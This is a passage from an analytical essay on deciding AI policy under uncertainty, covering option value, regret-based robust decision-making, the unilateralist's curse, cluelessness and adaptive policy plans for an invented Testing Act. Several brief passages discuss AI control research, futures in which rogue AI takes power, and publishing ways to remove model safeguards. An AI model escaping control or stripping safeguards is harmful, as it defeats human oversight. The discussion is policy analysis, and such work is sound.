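OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that can be preserved or cleared over two periods. Preserving it in both periods yields 320 units if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of its genetic resources, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farming yields 140 in either case. If high and low values are equally likely, deciding now to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. An owner who waits to learn the forest's value will preserve it if the value is high and clear it if the value is low, for an average of 230,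 so the option value is 40. If clearing the forest immediately were worth 200, an owner who ignored the possibility of learning would clear it, while one who took it into account would wait.

Fisher points out that the owner would gain nothing by postponing the decision without learning something in the meantime. The information is valuable only because the owner is still free to act on it.

Suppose parliament will know after one year whether the law with a four-year life does good or harm, even if it has not passed the law. Waiting for that year is worth 5.6 units, because a good law would then have three years left. Passing the law at once is worth only 2.5 units if repeal is impossible, but 6.25 if parliament is certain to repeal a harmful law after the first year. Parliament should therefore pass the law at once if the chance of repealing a harmful law is above five in six, and otherwise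 wait.

Repeal is often less certain than that because, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser conceded, rules tend to persist. Campaigns can be hard to reverse too. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes an example from its own history in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. It once promoted taking a well-paid job in order to give money away, an idea that easily attracted publicity, without being confident that this was the best option. Many people still think it is the group's top recommendation, although the group has said several times that it is not.

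Waiting can also have permanent effects. The OECD chapter describes this problem in climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions but cannot undo warming either. With AI, once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later law will recover every copy. Suppose that during the year of waiting there is a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 100 units, which a good law would have prevented. Waiting then adds an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.05 × 100, or 3.75 units. This is more than the 3.1 units that parliament would gain by waiting rather than passing a law it could never repeal, so it should act now. If the chance of the loss were 4 per cent, the added expected loss would be 3 units and parliament should wait.

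Irreversibility is a reason for caution about both passing laws and delaying them, so an argument that considers only one is incomplete. Whether it is better to act or wait can depend on a difference of one percentage point in a risk that nobody can measure that precisely.

There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a larger role for option value. The compensation people wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. The law in the example is closer to the Costa Rican case. If the possible harm were 10 units instead of 20, acting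 now would be worth 5 and learning the truth would add only 2.5. An analyst may gain more by improving the estimate of the harm than by refining the calculation of option value.

Parliament may also have options that fall between passing the full law and waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a landowner can develop part of the land. A law that applied only to the largest AI developers for the first year would be a similar compromise, though parliament would learn less from it if small developers respond differently.

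### Who will use the option

In the forest example, the owner who keeps the option also uses it later, but in politics someone else may use it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested preparing policies that would centralise control over AI and others that would spread it, so that a government could later choose whichever the situation required. Holden Karnofsky objected that giving a government such a choice is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in power or what goals they will have.

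He is right that the mathematics does not cover this case. Arrow and Fisher's model assumes that the person who chooses later has the same goals as the person who kept the choice open, so an option can't have a negative value. An option can have a negative value if their goals differ.

Suppose parliament gives the government a standing power to impose the law from the earlier example once its effects are known. A government that shares parliament's goals will use the power only if the law does good, so in its hands the power is worth 7.5 units. A hostile government will use it for its own purposes and do 20 units of harm whatever the evidence shows. If *b* is the probability that the government is hostile, the power is worth

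7.5 × (1 − *b*) − 20 × *b*.

This is negative if *b* is above 27 per cent. If *b* is above 18 per cent, parliament would do better to pass the law today, assuming it could not be abused. Even careful people who create an emergency power could easily underestimate a risk of that size, because they tend to picture themselves, or people like them, using it.

But if parliament did not create the power, a hostile government might take it anyway. If it would do so half the time, parliament's decision adds only 10 units of expected harm under such a government, and the power is worth creating unless *b* is above 43 per cent. A friendly government might also be able to get the power when it needed it, which would reduce the benefit of creating it in advance. Karnofsky's objection is therefore stronger for powers that a hostile government could not easily get by itself, such as a trained agency with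 access to every large data centre, than for powers that any government with a majority could create in a week.

Every course, including restraint, leaves some choices to people who may make them badly. A parliament that passes nothing leaves the next one free to pass something worse, and a law that expires after three years lets a future majority drop good rules as easily as bad ones. Choosing a permanent law or no law at all doesn't avoid this risk, so it makes sense to ask how much harm each power could do in the wrong hands. For example, a duty to collect incident reports gives a hostile government much less to abuse than a power to decide who may train a model.

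Karnofsky favours keeping some options open. In the same interview, he says it might be better to aim to get through the arrival of advanced AI without large changes in the balance of power, so that different coalitions could live differently and try different things. He isn't sure this would be the best outcome, but it would leave choices with many groups instead of one government. A hostile government could then do less damage, though the groups would find it harder to agree on a response to a common danger.

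### Choosing without agreed probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and the people who have to agree on an AI policy often can't agree on them. They may also disagree about how AI affects society or which outcomes are good. Decision theorists call this situation deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, proposes a method for it called robust decision-making. The aim is to find a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one.

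The method has five steps:

1. The people involved list the candidate policies, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways in which policies might lead to results, and the standards by which each of them would judge those results.
2. A computer works out what each policy would achieve in each of a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. For each future, analysts calculate the regret of each policy, which is how much worse it does than the best candidate in that future.
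4. They search for the futures in which a promising policy has high regret and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They change the policy to deal with these weaknesses, or add new candidates, and repeat the process.

Regret can also be measured as a proportion of the best possible result. Missing out on $100 matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million.

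Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust. Strategies that respond to new information did better, and the researchers then searched for futures in which even the most promising of these would fail.

The next table compares three AI policies in three possible futures. The figures are invented for illustration and show how much better or worse each policy does than passing no new law.

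| Future | No new law | Duty to report incidents | Compulsory licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are small | 0 | −2 | −15 |
| Risks are large and licensing works | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Risks are large and licences give false assurance | 0 | 10 | −20 |

Subtracting each figure from the best one in its row gives the regret:

| Future | No new law | Duty to report incidents | Compulsory licences |
|---|---|---|---|
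| Risks are small | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Risks are large and licensing works | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Risks are large and licences give false assurance | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Highest regret | 40 | 25 | 30 |

The reporting duty has the lowest maximum regret, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures. It does worst in the future where licensing would have worked, so a sensible next step is to look for a version that parliament could strengthen quickly if evidence of large risks appeared.

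The table also shows what someone would have to believe to prefer another policy. Passing no new law beats the reporting duty only if the probability that risks are small is above 83 per cent, or as much as 88 per cent in some cases. Someone who rules out false assurance should prefer licences if the probability of large risks is above 34 per cent. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below one of these thresholds.

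### How the choice of futures affects the answer

The most serious criticism of the method is that the result depends on which futures the analysts include. Any of the three policies can come out as the most robust, even if every figure in the original table stays the same. If the analysts leave out the future in which licences give false assurance, the maximum regret for licensing falls from 30 to 15, and licensing becomes the most robust policy. If they keep that future and add a far-fetched one, in which thieves obtain companies' confidential reports and do 45 units of harm under either law, passing no new law has the lowest maximum regret.

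The choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a temporary ban on training larger models, which would do 40 units of harm if risks are small, 60 units of good if they are large and licensing would have worked, and neither good nor harm in the remaining future. Adding the ban raises the reporting duty's highest regret to 45, because the duty does 45 units less good than the ban in the second future. The highest regret is 40 for the ban and 30 for licences, so licences are now the best choice by this measure. An advocate of licensing could therefore get it chosen by proposing a ban that nobody intends to adopt.

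Lempert and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They say their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, so analysts should include doubtful futures at first, then examine the ones that determine the result and remove any that prove implausible. They also report that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose rule of minimising the highest regret inspired their approach, knew that the rule could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, that participants could manipulate it by lying, and that it gives one person's view as much weight as a view held by thousands. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for low regret across many futures and value systems and leave the final judgement to people, who can see which futures they are treating as unimportant.

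Studies of water management suggest that the problem is real even with good models. In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) searched for robust designs using different groups of climate scenarios and found that the resulting designs differed in important ways. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* adds that analysts who decline to say which futures are likely still make assumptions about how widely each factor can vary and whether the factors are independent. An analyst of AI risks who considers only a range from small to moderate in effect gives large risks a probability of zero.

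These studies concern rivers and rainfall, which scientists have measured for decades. AI analysts have much less to guide their choice of futures, so that choice is likely to affect their results at least as much. The method is more useful for finding how a policy could fail than for proving that one policy is best. A regret table would be more convincing if supporters and opponents of licensing built it together, since each side would have a reason to include futures the other would rather leave out.

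### When anyone can act alone

A careful decision by one group may not be enough if several groups can take the same step. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse what happens when any one group can act without the others' consent. They assume that every group wants to promote the common good and that none has biased judgement. Even then, the groups will collectively act too often, because the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

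If *N* actors consider a harmful step independently, and each wrongly approves it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

If ten actors are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Actors who read the same reports and talk to the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would usually be lower, though not below 10 per cent.

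Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In AI governance, the unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to campaigns, grants and the publication of sensitive findings, which need nobody else's approval. It matters less for a national law, which needs a majority. State laws fall in between. If companies change their products everywhere to comply with the strictest state, a harmful rule adopted by one state affects the whole country. If each of the 50 states has an independent 2 per cent chance of adopting a particular harmful rule, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

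The same problem can block good actions when any one party can veto them. If ten countries must all approve a beneficial AI treaty, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example, although some of those vetoes reflect national interests more than honest mistakes.

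One of the three kinds of remedy they suggest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous, and people often still disagree afterwards.

Each actor can also become more cautious without consulting anyone. The winner of an auction is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, someone thinking of acting alone can ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when a project's value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in each actor's estimate have the same standard deviation. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

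The last remedy is for actors to defer to the group about what to do, even if they still disagree about who is right. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. In the example with ten actors, a harmful step would win a majority only if at least six voted for it by mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

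Voting works well in this example because each voter is usually right. If each of the ten had only a 40 per cent chance of recognising a good but unfamiliar step, a majority would approve it 17 per cent of the time. But if all were free to act alone, at least one would take it 99 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. They concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that it is unclear whether their principle would have done good in the past. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against them.

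Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess independent action helped. Neither side has a count of good and bad cases. The outcome also depends on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have prepared to act but chose not to, and everyone else the action would affect. For instance, a poll of organisations that fund AI safety work would leave out small companies that might have to close because of a rule those organisations support.

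Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with many cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs should pursue ideas that most people expect to fail, because society gains from the few that succeed. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

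Armstrong's test separates cases that might otherwise look alike. A legislator who introduces an unpopular AI bill is like the drug researcher, because committees, opponents or a vote can still stop the bill before it does damage. A researcher who publishes a way to remove a model's safeguards has no later check to rely on, and should give much more weight to colleagues who think it should stay private. People can also defer too much before anyone has objected. 80,000 Hours warns that qualified people sometimes notice a gap and do nothing, because they assume someone else is dealing with it or someone better will come along.

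## Whether the overall effect can be known at all

Calculating option value or regret requires some estimate of how much good or harm an action would do in total. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make one. For a governance action, their argument has four steps:

1. The action's indirect effects, added up over time, outweigh its direct ones.
2. There are reasons to expect some of these indirect effects to be good and others to be bad.
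3. Nobody has grounds for weighing these reasons against each other.
4. So nobody has a reason, based on total effects, to prefer taking the action to not taking it.

This goes further than ordinary sign uncertainty. An analyst who gives the Testing Act a 60 per cent chance of working and a 15 per cent chance of backfiring can still calculate an expected value. If the argument is right, the analyst cannot defend any such percentages after taking every consequence into account.

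### Unforeseeable effects that cancel

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used a version of this worry against consequentialism, the view that consequences determine whether an act is right. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), illustrates the problem with someone who helps an old lady across the road and slightly delays other people on their way home. If one of them conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child than they would otherwise have had, and everything that child and its descendants do will be a consequence of the good deed.

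Even if such effects are random, they accumulate over the centuries rather than cancel out. If each one is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total is on average about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

But a decision depends on what people can expect beforehand. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If both stories get the same probability, they don't affect which choice has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this the simple problem of cluelessness and considers it harmless.

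Lenman would not accept that last step, because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The rule can give contradictory answers. The chance that a book of unknown colour is red is one in two if the possibilities are red and not red, but one in ten if they are ten colours including red. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the rule. People sensibly use narrower versions when they call a coin toss even, and so do statisticians when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and harder cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

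### Specific reasons on both sides

The harder cases involve complex cluelessness, in which people have specific reasons to expect good indirect effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to compare the two. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Governments may also provide less health care themselves when outsiders pay for it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

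Strict AI licensing may make a loss of control over AI less likely but also concentrate power. The first effect depends on how AI systems behave and the second on how people with power behave, so evidence about one is little help in judging the other.

### A range that straddles zero

The licensing scheme from the earlier example halves the risk of losing control of AI but adds two percentage points to the risk of a power grab. It therefore reduces total risk by *L*/2 − 2 percentage points, where *L* is the initial risk of losing control, in per cent. At the lowest estimate of *L* that Rob Wiblin mentioned, 0.1 per cent, the scheme adds 1.95 points of risk, and at the highest, 50 per cent, it removes 23.

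Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the matter, even for an analyst who finds both ends reasonable, because the middle depends on the scale. The arithmetic midpoint between 0.1 and 50 per cent is about 25 per cent, and at that level the scheme removes 10.5 points of risk. The geometric midpoint is about 2.2 per cent, which is 22 times the lowest figure and a twenty-second of the highest. At that level the scheme adds 0.9 points.

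An analyst using imprecise probabilities keeps every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of choosing one, and calculates the expected value for each. Here the expected values range from −1.95 to +23, and the analyst doesn't claim that those near the middle are more likely than the rest. Because some of these values are negative and others are positive, the analyst cannot say whether the scheme is better or worse than no scheme.

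That is different from a tie between licensing and no licensing, where any small improvement to the scheme would make licensing the better option. With the range, an improvement worth half a point moves the ends to −1.45 and +23.5, and the analyst still can't tell which option is better.

Greaves compares three rules for choosing in this situation. Under the most permissive, parliament may pass or reject the scheme, because neither option is worse on every probability in the set. Under the strictest, both choices are wrong, because each is worse on at least one of those probabilities. Under the third, there is no fact about which choice is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why people find such decisions uncomfortable.

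She also takes seriously the view that there is no special problem here, and a rational person settles on a probability and acts on it. Some critics of imprecise probabilities add that people who commit to exact numbers make better decisions in practice. The best support for this comes from forecasting, where people can check predictions about elections or wars within a few years. Nobody has ever been able to check a forecast of a law's total effect on the future, so success in predicting elections or wars is weak evidence that people can predict such effects.

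### Effects nobody has thought of yet

In *Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Greaves's paper, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) states a premise that the four steps leave implicit. The premise is that someone who cares impartially about everyone an action affects can justify preferring that action only by arguing that its total consequences are better in expectation. He then argues that people understand those consequences too coarsely to make any such comparison. His conclusion applies only to this impartial standpoint and leaves in place other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

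DiGiovanni's main addition, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), is the idea of unawareness, meaning that many of an action's possible consequences have not occurred to anyone. The paper gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of AI systems. A campaigner might realise for the first time that public sympathy for these systems could help dangerous ones take over. That would give the campaigner a reason to suspect that other undiscovered effects are bad too, but no obvious way to decide how strongly to suspect it. Each such discovery also gives a reason to doubt that undiscovered effects cancel out as they do in the simple cases.

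The effects people have already thought of may also be a biased sample. People eager to act think more readily of benefits, while nervous people think more readily of dangers, and both depend on what they happen to have read. In the comments on *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, its writer told a commenter that every item had been known for years, but that the list was probably incomplete. Another commenter then suggested adding that safety tools with privileged access to AI systems could give attackers a way in, as security software often has.

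DiGiovanni applies his argument to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they try to. He imagines four long-term futures, in which power belongs to rogue AI, to benevolent humans, to malevolent humans, or to none of these. He then estimates how the research would change the probability of each future, and how good each would be. In one version, the research makes a rogue-AI future 2 percentage points less likely. One of those points goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to the remaining futures. The net effect is

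−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If a future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the result is −0.0122. The table gives this pair of estimates and two other pairs. The two estimates in each row differ only in the item named and in any probabilities that had to shift to balance it.

| What changes | Hopeful estimate | Net effect | Gloomy estimate | Net effect |
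|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of a rogue-AI future | 0.5 points lower | +0.0005 | 0.5 points higher | −0.0045 |
| Which futures become likelier as rogue AI becomes less likely | Benevolent humans | +0.0010 | Mostly the remaining futures | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni stresses that he made the numbers up, so they show how the sign could change, but not that it is likely to. The first row is the least persuasive, since its gloomy estimate makes a future under rogue AI (0.7) better than one under benevolent humans (0.2). The other rows don't need that assumption. For example, the research could raise the chance of a rogue-AI future if it made companies complacent through false assurance, a familiar danger.

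The width of the ranges is disputed. DiGiovanni quotes a 2021 paper in which Greaves and William MacAskill say that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one implying that efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such efforts could backfire. Neither claim is based on past efforts whose total effects anyone has measured.

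### Odds barely above even

Holden Karnofsky comes close to accepting the whole argument but still works on AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the odds that a project will improve the very long-term future at worse than 51 to 49. He said the figure would get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people learned more about all the considerations they had missed.

In effect, he rejects the third step, since even a tiny advantage requires some ability to weigh good effects against bad. He is right that near-even odds don't rule out acting. A project with a 51 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of 2 units, and the stakes in AI could be much larger. But if the possible harm were just 5 per cent greater than the possible benefit, the expected value would be negative. The odds alone therefore don't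 justify a project, and few people could estimate the benefits and harms of an AI policy to within 5 per cent.

Karnofsky also expects the odds to improve when many people work on different projects, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. With 100 independent projects, the chance that together they do more good than harm is about 54 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about 98 per cent. If they all rest on the same mistaken belief, for instance about who will end up controlling AI, the chance stays at 51 per cent however many there are. This gives funders a reason to support projects with different assumptions, but it doesn't show how anyone could know that the original figure is 51 per cent rather than 49.

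### Counting only the effects one can foresee

Another reply is to decide based on the effects that people can weigh and set the others aside. Its supporters need to claim only that effects nobody can weigh give no reason either way, not that those effects cancel out. Accepting this reply means rejecting DiGiovanni's premise that a justification must cover all the consequences.

DiGiovanni objects that the line between the two groups of effects is arbitrary. One analyst of the licensing scheme might treat a drop in accidents over the next five years as foreseeable, set aside the scheme's long-term effects on power, and support it. Another might say that licensing will foreseeably leave fewer companies in control of AI but that its effect on catastrophic risk can't be predicted, and so oppose it.

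Parliament can make the choice less arbitrary by stating a law's goals and review date before it knows the results. Brian Potter's preliminary study of US federal laws is also some evidence that people foresee the nearer effects of laws fairly well.

DiGiovanni would trust judgements of limited scope when people understand how an action produces its results and have often succeeded in similar situations. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that this happens when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. A five-year prediction about incidents under the Testing Act comes much closer to meeting his conditions than a prediction about the whole future of humanity, but AI laws have few precedents and even the five-year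 prediction may fail.

Greaves raises a related doubt about how much the argument proves. Governments face complex cluelessness whenever they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, and individuals face it when they choose a job. Most people think it is a mistake to be paralysed by such choices. So either they should worry much more about everyday decisions, or this kind of uncertainty is a poor reason for special alarm about decisions with larger stakes.

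### Actions that look good on many views

Some actions may avoid the second step because they are beneficial on every view that people take seriously. Suppose a duty to report incidents cuts the risk of losing control of AI by a twentieth and, by exposing abuses of power, lowers the chance that a small group seizes control by up to half a percentage point. If the initial risk of losing control is between 0.1 and 50 per cent, the duty removes between 0.005 and 3 percentage points of risk in total. The benefit may be tiny, but it is positive throughout the range, so people who fear rogue AI and people who fear powerful companies can both support the duty.

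This establishes only that the duty is better than nothing. Licensing could leave risk almost 2 points higher than the duty would, or 20 points lower, depending on the initial risk. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one policy is better than another only if it does better under every probability in the set, so licensing and the duty are incomparable. The duty also looks good only on the views that somebody has listed. As with robust decision-making, leaving out a possible future can change the answer. For example, the duty would be harmful if thieves obtained companies' confidential reports, as in the earlier case. Searching for agreement can show which disagreements about known effects don't affect the choice, but it can't rule out effects that nobody has considered.

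### Doing nothing is no safer

If nobody can weigh the total effects of passing a bill, nobody can weigh those of rejecting it either, so the argument does not support opponents who might use it to defend leaving things as they are. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* points out that doing nothing is also doing something. DiGiovanni agrees and says he does not privilege inaction.

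The reply defeats this use of the argument, but it provides no reason to act. Parliament still has to choose between two options whose total effects it cannot compare, so it needs reasons of another kind. It may have promised voters protection from a particular danger, or have a duty to people whom AI systems are already harming. Other reasons of this kind favour restraint, such as a commitment not to restrict what people do without good evidence. People who disagree about these duties will still disagree about the bill, but they can debate the duties without predicting the next thousand years.

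### What monitoring can still detect

Indicators can reveal specific damage even if the total effect stays unknown. Officials can find out whether customers dropped their own checks after the Testing Act, or whether small developers closed because of it. If so, they have evidence that the Act harms a goal they have chosen to protect, and they can change the part responsible. Changing the Act and leaving it alone would both have effects that officials can't foresee.

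Reviewers should therefore choose a question they can answer, such as whether the Act reduced serious incidents over five years without forcing more than a certain number of firms to close. They should also list the effects they did not assess. Otherwise, readers may take fewer serious incidents as proof that the Act was good overall, or a few closures as proof that it was bad.

Monitoring can sometimes also settle whether the known effects are positive or negative on balance. Licensing breaks even at an initial risk of 4 per cent, so if evidence ruled out risks below 5 per cent, the estimated effect would range from +0.5 to +23 and be entirely positive. Evidence that lowered the upper limit on the risk from 50 to 30 per cent would leave the sign as uncertain as before. Officials who want to resolve this dispute should look for evidence that would rule out risks on one side of 4 per cent.

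They could also record how often a review uncovers an important effect that nobody had listed when the law passed. DiGiovanni suggests something similar for forecasting: testing methods in fields that differ in how common such surprises have been. If the third review of an AI law still finds new effects large enough to change the verdict, its estimate of the overall effect deserves little confidence. A review that finds none is more reassuring if people who opposed the law helped to look for them.

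## Policies designed to be revised

A review that uncovers an unexpected harm achieves nothing if nobody has to act on it. The makers of an adaptive policy decide at the start what would make them change it, and who must then do so. Such a policy has five working parts:

- an assumption that must hold if the policy is to succeed
- an indicator that shows whether the assumption still holds
- a trigger, which is a value of the indicator, fixed in advance, that starts a review or a change
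- a prepared response
- a body that has to act when the indicator reaches the trigger

### Finding the assumptions

RAND, the institute behind robust decision-making, developed a method for the first of these parts while working for the US Army at the end of the Cold War. The army had been planning for the single most likely future, which became risky once nobody could say what that future was. The method, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions it depends on.

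An assumption needs watching if it is both load-bearing (the plan fails without it) and vulnerable (events could plausibly overturn it within the plan's lifetime). Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* uses the example of dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The other person's willingness to come is load-bearing in any case, but it is fairly safe with a spouse and vulnerable on a first date.

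Planners can respond to a weak assumption in three ways. They can watch for a signpost, which is a warning that the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. They can take a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as booking the table. Or they can take a hedging action, which prepares for its failure, such as asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow a car if yours broke down.

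The dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody has stated. In 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to expect the economy to keep booming, which surprised him. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Outsiders can sometimes spot unstated assumptions more easily, so a parliament could publish the assumptions behind a bill and invite the bill's opponents to add any that are missing.

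There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they propose judging theirs by whether planners find it useful. That would be weak evidence, because men in the Cambridge-Somerville study also thought they had been helped, even though the treated group did worse than the control group on several measures.

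### Preparing the next step

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts and triggers with a way to plan what comes next. An adaptation tipping point is the set of conditions under which a measure stops meeting its objectives. The measure's sell-by date is when those conditions arrive, which depends on how the future unfolds. Planners estimate this date for many scenarios and need only a rough answer, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

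They then draw a map like a metro map, on which each line is a measure and each interchange is a chance to switch. In one illustration, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Two of the four alternatives would meet the targets for the rest of the century. The third works for only about five years before planners have to switch again, and the fourth works in every scenario but one. A planner might still choose the fourth if it is cheap and switching later will be possible.

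Planners can keep a policy after it reaches a trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish defensive actions, which protect the policy without changing it, from corrective actions, which adjust it. Planners can also take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. They reassess the whole policy only when the assumptions critical to its success have clearly failed.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The plan for London's flood defences shows the parts working together. It dates from 2012 and covers 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). It relies on the Thames Barrier, whose gates shut out exceptionally high tides, and on river walls and embankments.

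One assumption is that the barrier will not have to close too often. Closures leave less time for maintenance, and the Environment Agency warns in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* that too many could make the barrier unreliable. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. By 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, an average of about five a year, but as the sea rises it will increasingly have to close for ordinary high tides. The prepared response is to raise the walls upstream so that higher tides can pass safely.

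Walls take years to build, so starting only when closures reached 50 a year would be too late. The agency therefore uses sea-level projections to estimate when closures will reach that number and sets the deadline for the walls accordingly. The planned heights stay the same at each review, and only the dates change.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The 2021 check found that the sea at Southend had risen by 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. River flows seemed to be increasing too, but they varied so much that the agency could not rule out chance.

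The first full update, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave time for planning and approval before the chosen scheme has to be working in 2070. In 2012 the agency favoured two schemes. During the update it found that the costs and benefits of the alternatives were closer than it had thought, so all seven schemes remain open.

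The weakest part seems to have been the body obliged to act. Landowners, councils and others share the work, and they told the agency to make their responsibilities clearer. The agency also published the update late, in April 2023 instead of 2022 as planned.

The Thames plan shows that an organisation can revise a long-term policy in response to measurements, but not that London is safer than it would have been under a fixed plan with generous margins. Flood planners also have advantages that AI regulators lack. The sea rises slowly, and few people would profit from misreporting its level.

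### A plan for the Testing Act

Parliament could write a similar plan for the invented Testing Act. One of the Act's most vulnerable assumptions is that customers will keep checking the models themselves. The Act reduces incidents from 40 a year to 32 and yields a surplus of $40 million, which is the value of one and a third incidents. Suppose incidents would rise from 32 to 48 if all customers dropped their checks, and proportionately less if only some did. If we ignore what those customers save, the Act would stop being worth its cost once about 8 per cent had dropped their checks, and it would backfire, raising incidents above 40, once more than half had.

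If 3 per cent of customers drop their checks each year, the Act will stop being worthwhile in less than three years, although it would not backfire for about seventeen. At 1 per cent a year, it would remain worthwhile for eight years. A regulator that needs a year to respond should plan for the faster rate and act once about 5 per cent of customers have dropped their checks. A survey of 400 customers would measure a share that small to within about two percentage points, so the regulator should expect some false alarms and keep its first response cheap.

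The rest of the plan might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Prepared response | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers keep their own checks | Yearly survey of 400 customers | 5% have dropped them | Test certificates must list the dangers the tests did not cover | Regulator, within 90 days |
| Laboratories find what developers miss | Share of serious faults that developers had not already found | Below 10% for two years | Drop the tests that find nothing new | Regulator, within six months |
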